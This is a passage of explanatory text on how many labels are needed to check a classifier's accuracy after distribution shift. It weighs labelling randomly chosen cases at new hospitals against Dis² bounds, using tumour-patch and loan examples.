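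Results for each class also require more labels. A classifier that misses every tumour can still have an overall accuracy of 95% if only 5% of the patches contain one. To get about 200 tumour patches from a random sample, a pathologist would have to label about 4,000 patches. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* analyses how many labels prediction sets need. For two classes, with a required coverage of 90% in each and δ = 1%, its procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples of each class. If a class has fewer, the procedure has to include that class in every set.

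*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* warns that retraining a flexible model on few target labels, instead of using them to measure its accuracy, can fit random errors. In its example with randomly corrupted labels, the classifier's reliability is the same for every input, so only one number has to be estimated from the target labels. If nothing has changed between source and target, retraining can make the model's confidence less reliable.

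Labels are a good choice when someone can label randomly chosen cases before the decision. Labelling only the patches that doctors found suspicious would measure accuracy only on suspicious patches. The labels must also follow the labelling rule used at the new hospital. Any of the warning signs above strengthens the case for buying labels, because it weakens the reason for trusting Dis².

The choice is harder when there are many targets. Labelling 200 patches at each of 50 hospitals takes 10,000 labels, whereas computing 50 Dis² bounds takes only unlabelled patches. A sensible compromise is to compute all the bounds, then label patches at hospitals where the bound is below the required accuracy or there is a warning sign.

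In some fields, no amount of money can get labels in time. The bank in the earlier loan example waits months for them and never gets them for applicants it refused. When the labels for January's loans arrive in autumn, the bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on January's borrowers and test whether the Dis² assumption held for that shift. It must still rely on unlabelled data for autumn's applicants.
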